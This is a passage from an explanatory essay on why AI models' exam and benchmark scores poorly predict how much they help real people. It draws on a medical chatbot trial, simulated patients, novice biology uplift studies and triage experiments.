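In another pair of conversations, two people described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told the first to lie down in a dark room and the second to seek emergency care. Only the second had said that the headache came on suddenly, though Bean and colleagues present the pair as an example of inconsistency. Someone writing an exam question about this condition would include the sudden onset.

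The second drop came from what people did with the suggestions. Models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Of the conditions that people named in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so they would have done almost as well by choosing at random from the model's suggestions.

### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. The first used 236 MedQA exam questions that mentioned the same conditions. The models usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people. In 26 of the 30 comparisons (three models on ten scenarios), the exam score was higher than the share of users who chose the right course of action. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20% on the scenario. Overall, the two scores were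 largely unrelated.

This is good evidence that a high exam score doesn't guarantee good results for users. It is weaker evidence that exam scores are useless for choosing between models, because the trial included only three models. It mainly compared topics, to see whether a model that does well on exam questions about pneumonia, for example, also helps people with pneumonia. Some topics had very few questions (six for tinnitus and ten for subarachnoid haemorrhage), which makes their scores too imprecise to correlate strongly with users' results.

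For the second test, GPT-4o played the patient. It read a scenario, talked to one of the three models and answered the same questions as the human participants, ten times for each model and scenario. These simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, both well above the rates for real people. Their answers also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or none did.

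The simulated scores poorly predicted which scenarios people would find hard. In scenarios where simulated patients did ten points better at choosing a course of action, real people did only two or three points better. For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores were unrelated.

Developers still test with simulated patients, partly because this puts nobody at risk. Patwardhan, Verma and colleagues (2026) tested a product from the health company Verily this way before trying it in clinics (*Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review*). Simulation is a sensible way to find gross errors, but the Oxford results suggest it would miss many of the ways patients describe things badly or misunderstand the reply.

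The Oxford trial was a simulation too. Its participants weren't ill, and each earned £2.25. A person in real pain might try harder or panic, and would have to notice the symptoms instead of reading them on a page. The models date from 2024, when most chatbots didn't yet reason at length before answering.

### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a longer, hands-on experiment with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They were given five tasks that together represent stages of producing a virus. Participants worked alone in a supervised laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

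Everyone first had four hours of training in using language models. The researchers then randomly assigned 77 people to use models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

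The main outcome was whether people completed all three central tasks. Four people with access to models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). One of the available models was o3, which had outscored 94% of the virologists who took the Virology Capabilities Test.

The clearest sign of help was in cell culture, which means keeping cells alive and growing. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they finished about six days sooner. If the models made no difference, a gap at least this large in their favour would still occur about 6% of the time. Among people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the corresponding probability was about 2.5%. Both probabilities come from tests that look only for an improvement, and would roughly double in a test that also allowed for harm. Because of this, and because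 cell culture was one of several tasks compared, the evidence of help is moderate.

The models may still have helped, despite the overall result. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the central tasks. Because so few people in either group did, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion. People with models also got further through the tasks. For 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a higher share of the model group than of the internet group completed the step.

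Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical analysis and estimated that models make success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. It still makes a very large effect unlikely for novices using mid-2025 models.

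They offer several explanations for the gap between this modest help and the models' excellent scores on written tests:

- **Experts write the test questions.** A novice may not know the right terms, what to ask next or when an answer is wrong. On a task that required analysing DNA sequences, the models often gave wrong answers. People with models requested materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct.
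- **People may not have got the best out of the models.** For example, 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture for a model to examine. But those who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at cell culture. That comparison can mislead, because people who are struggling may also ask for more help.
- **Some skills are hard to learn from text.** Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

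Between the second and eighth weeks, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

The laboratory setting limits what anyone can conclude about misuse. The researchers made the work easier than starting from nothing by supplying the equipment and materials, dividing the work into distinct tasks and simplifying some of them. They also made it harder by barring participants from studying the tasks outside the sessions.

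### Novices answering biology questions

A third experiment found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer, either with several language models or with only the internet. The problems came from eight benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test and Humanity's Last Exam.

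Ten participants with backgrounds such as English, psychology and film answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each, with or without models. Participants had up to an hour and a half for a typical multiple-choice question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

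Zhang and colleagues report that models made novices 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. After statistical adjustment, accuracy increased about three and a half times, from about 5% to just over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without models and 27.7% with them. On a similar test about human pathogens, they scored 10.4% without models and 41.3% with them.

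The novices with models beat experts without them on three of the four benchmarks that had an expert score, including the Virology Capabilities Test. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had up to 90. Ten people also gave most of the study's answers, so a few unusually good or bad participants could have noticeably changed the results.

The models often scored higher alone than novices did when using them. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone, while novices using them scored 25.3%. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better.

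Because these were mostly test items, a participant could paste the whole question into a model and submit its reply. The study therefore shows that models help novices answer such items, which isn't the same as helping them do biology. Some of the tasks were closer to real work. On one programming task, people with models averaged 77.8%, and those without averaged 16.7%. On the longest task, a detailed design problem, there was no clear difference (53.4% with models and 58.2% without). Zhang and colleagues suggest this was because they had given everyone the scientific paper containing most of the information needed for the task. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this result is less reliable than the others.

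### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in what they left for the user to do:

| | Oxford trial | Laboratory trial | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who asks the question | The user | The user | A specialist, in writing |
| Who selects the facts | The user, from a page of details | The user, from what is on the bench | The question writer |
| What the user does with the advice | Weighs several suggestions | Carries it out by hand | Often just submits it |
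| How closely the task resembles a test | Partly, since one question has five options | Hardly at all | Very closely, apart from the longest tasks |

The age of the models can't explain why the two biology studies disagree, because both used models from about the middle of 2025. Model age might explain some of the difference between the Oxford trial and the computer-based study. The participants, subjects and hours of work also differed, so the three experiments don't show how much each row of the table matters. Smaller studies that varied one thing at a time give some idea of this.

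*Performance of DeepSeek V3.2 and ChatGPT 5.1 in Musculoskeletal Triage* tested the effect of missing facts, using the records of 160 patients with low back pain. The researchers first gave each model only the patient's main complaint, then added the answers to a structured questionnaire. ChatGPT 5.1's triage accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.1%, and DeepSeek V3.2's from 84.4% to 90.6%.

Real patients' messages are harder mainly because they leave out facts, and informal wording seems to matter much less when the facts are complete. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) rewrote 60 published medical cases as messages from patients, without adding or removing any facts. A doctor checked every rewrite. Six models from early 2026 gave an acceptable answer 81.8% of the time with the original exam-style prompt,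 and 84.4% when they read the patient's message and replied with an answer letter.

Ordinary people may also struggle to tell good advice from bad. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to patient-style questions. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between the three chatbots, while the laypeople rated all three favourably. Ten people is a small sample, but the result matches the Oxford trial, in which people chose among the models' suggestions barely better than at random.

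An invented calculation shows how these losses add up in a restaurant. Suppose the model advises correctly 85% of the time when it has all the facts. Managers supply all the facts in 70% of conversations, and they follow correct advice 80% of the time. If the model is no use without the facts, it leads to the right decision in

0.85 × 0.70 × 0.80 ≈ 48%

of cases. Raising the model's score to 95% would bring this to 53%. Getting managers to supply all the facts 90% of the time, perhaps by having the model ask for them, would bring it to 61%. Managers would also get some cases right without help, which is why a trial needs a control group.

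### Whether the gap has narrowed

Models have become better at choosing the right course of action. The 2024 models in the Oxford trial chose correctly 56% of the time on their own, and the early-2026 models tested by Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave an acceptable answer about 82% of the time. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two tests used different cases. The later test also had four levels of urgency instead of five, and accepted either of two neighbouring levels in 24 of its 60 cases.

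It is harder to say whether the public now gets more out of these models, but a much larger trial in China could help answer that. It compared laypeople using DeepSeek with laypeople using a search engine on 48 short medical cases between April and July 2025, according to a trial registry record reproduced in Syfrah (2025). AI Analytics' *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* lists an actual enrolment of 6,360.

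The trial had two advantages over the Oxford design. Each person made a first guess before using either tool, so the researchers could measure how much the tool changed their answer. The researchers also gave the same cases to four models alone and to 33 doctors. However, they excluded people who used a model if they finished in under six minutes, and people who used a search engine only if they finished in under three. If hurried users make more mistakes, this rule could make the model look better than it is. The registry record describes the design but includes no results.

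People with some medical training do benefit from using a language model. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomly divided 68 students into two groups. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. This fits the explanation above, since medical students should be better than most patients at recognizing which details matter and judging the reply.

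Adding a trained person doesn't reliably improve on the model alone. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors with a model made better diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, but weren't necessarily better than the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of many such studies, also found that the combination didn't always perform better, and described the evidence as preliminary.

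Chatbots have also begun to ask the questions. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports on a study at one hospital in which doctors watched every conversation. The doctors never had to stop one under the safety rules they had set in advance, though they corrected or added to as many as six. That is encouraging for this design, in which patients don't have to know what to mention. But the study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the patients were better off than they would have been with a form or a nurse.

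None of these studies repeats the Oxford trial with models from late 2026. They give good reason to think that models' own answers have improved and that trained users benefit, but they don't show how much that improvement helps an untrained person who asks a vague question.

### What fixed-answer tests can still do

Adam Mahdi, senior author of the Oxford trial, says in a mivision article (2026) that "we cannot rely on standardised tests alone" to decide whether these systems are safe for the public. A defender of such tests could agree and still argue that a low score might rule out a capability, and that a good score might at least measure the model's own contribution to a joint task.

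The three experiments don't really test the first claim, because the models people used in them mostly had good scores already. The claim still sounds reasonable, since a model that can't choose what to do with warm rice when it has every fact and four options probably couldn't guide a confused manager to the right decision. The Oxford results are consistent with the claim, as people using the models did worse on average than the models alone.

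Two results give further reason to distrust a low score. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the right letter in none of 25 attempts at one asthma case, yet recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. An evaluator who saw only the letters would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't recognize the emergency. Zhang and colleagues found that novices using models scored 27.8% on Humanity's Last Exam, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. That comparison used only 18 questions, and a few participants found some of them online, so the lead may not be real. Still, people can search the web, compare several models and ask again, which can make up for one model's weakness.

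The second claim holds up better. Bean and colleagues needed the models' solo scores to work out where things went wrong. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time on their own, so the researchers could look for the problem in the conversations. If the models had managed only 35%, the obvious remedy would have been a model with more medical knowledge.

But in a conversation, the model also has to notice when a question is incomplete, ask for the missing information and explain its advice clearly. In the four emergency cases that Fraile Navarro and colleagues examined most closely, the models answering in free text often made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. A test with a single message can't show what would have happened next.

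The fifth question in the refrigerator test, about which missing fact the manager needs, covers a little of this. A model that answers correctly can identify a missing fact when told to look for one. Testing whether it would ask for that fact when a manager types only "rice was warm this morning, ok to use?" requires a conversation, preferably with a real manager.
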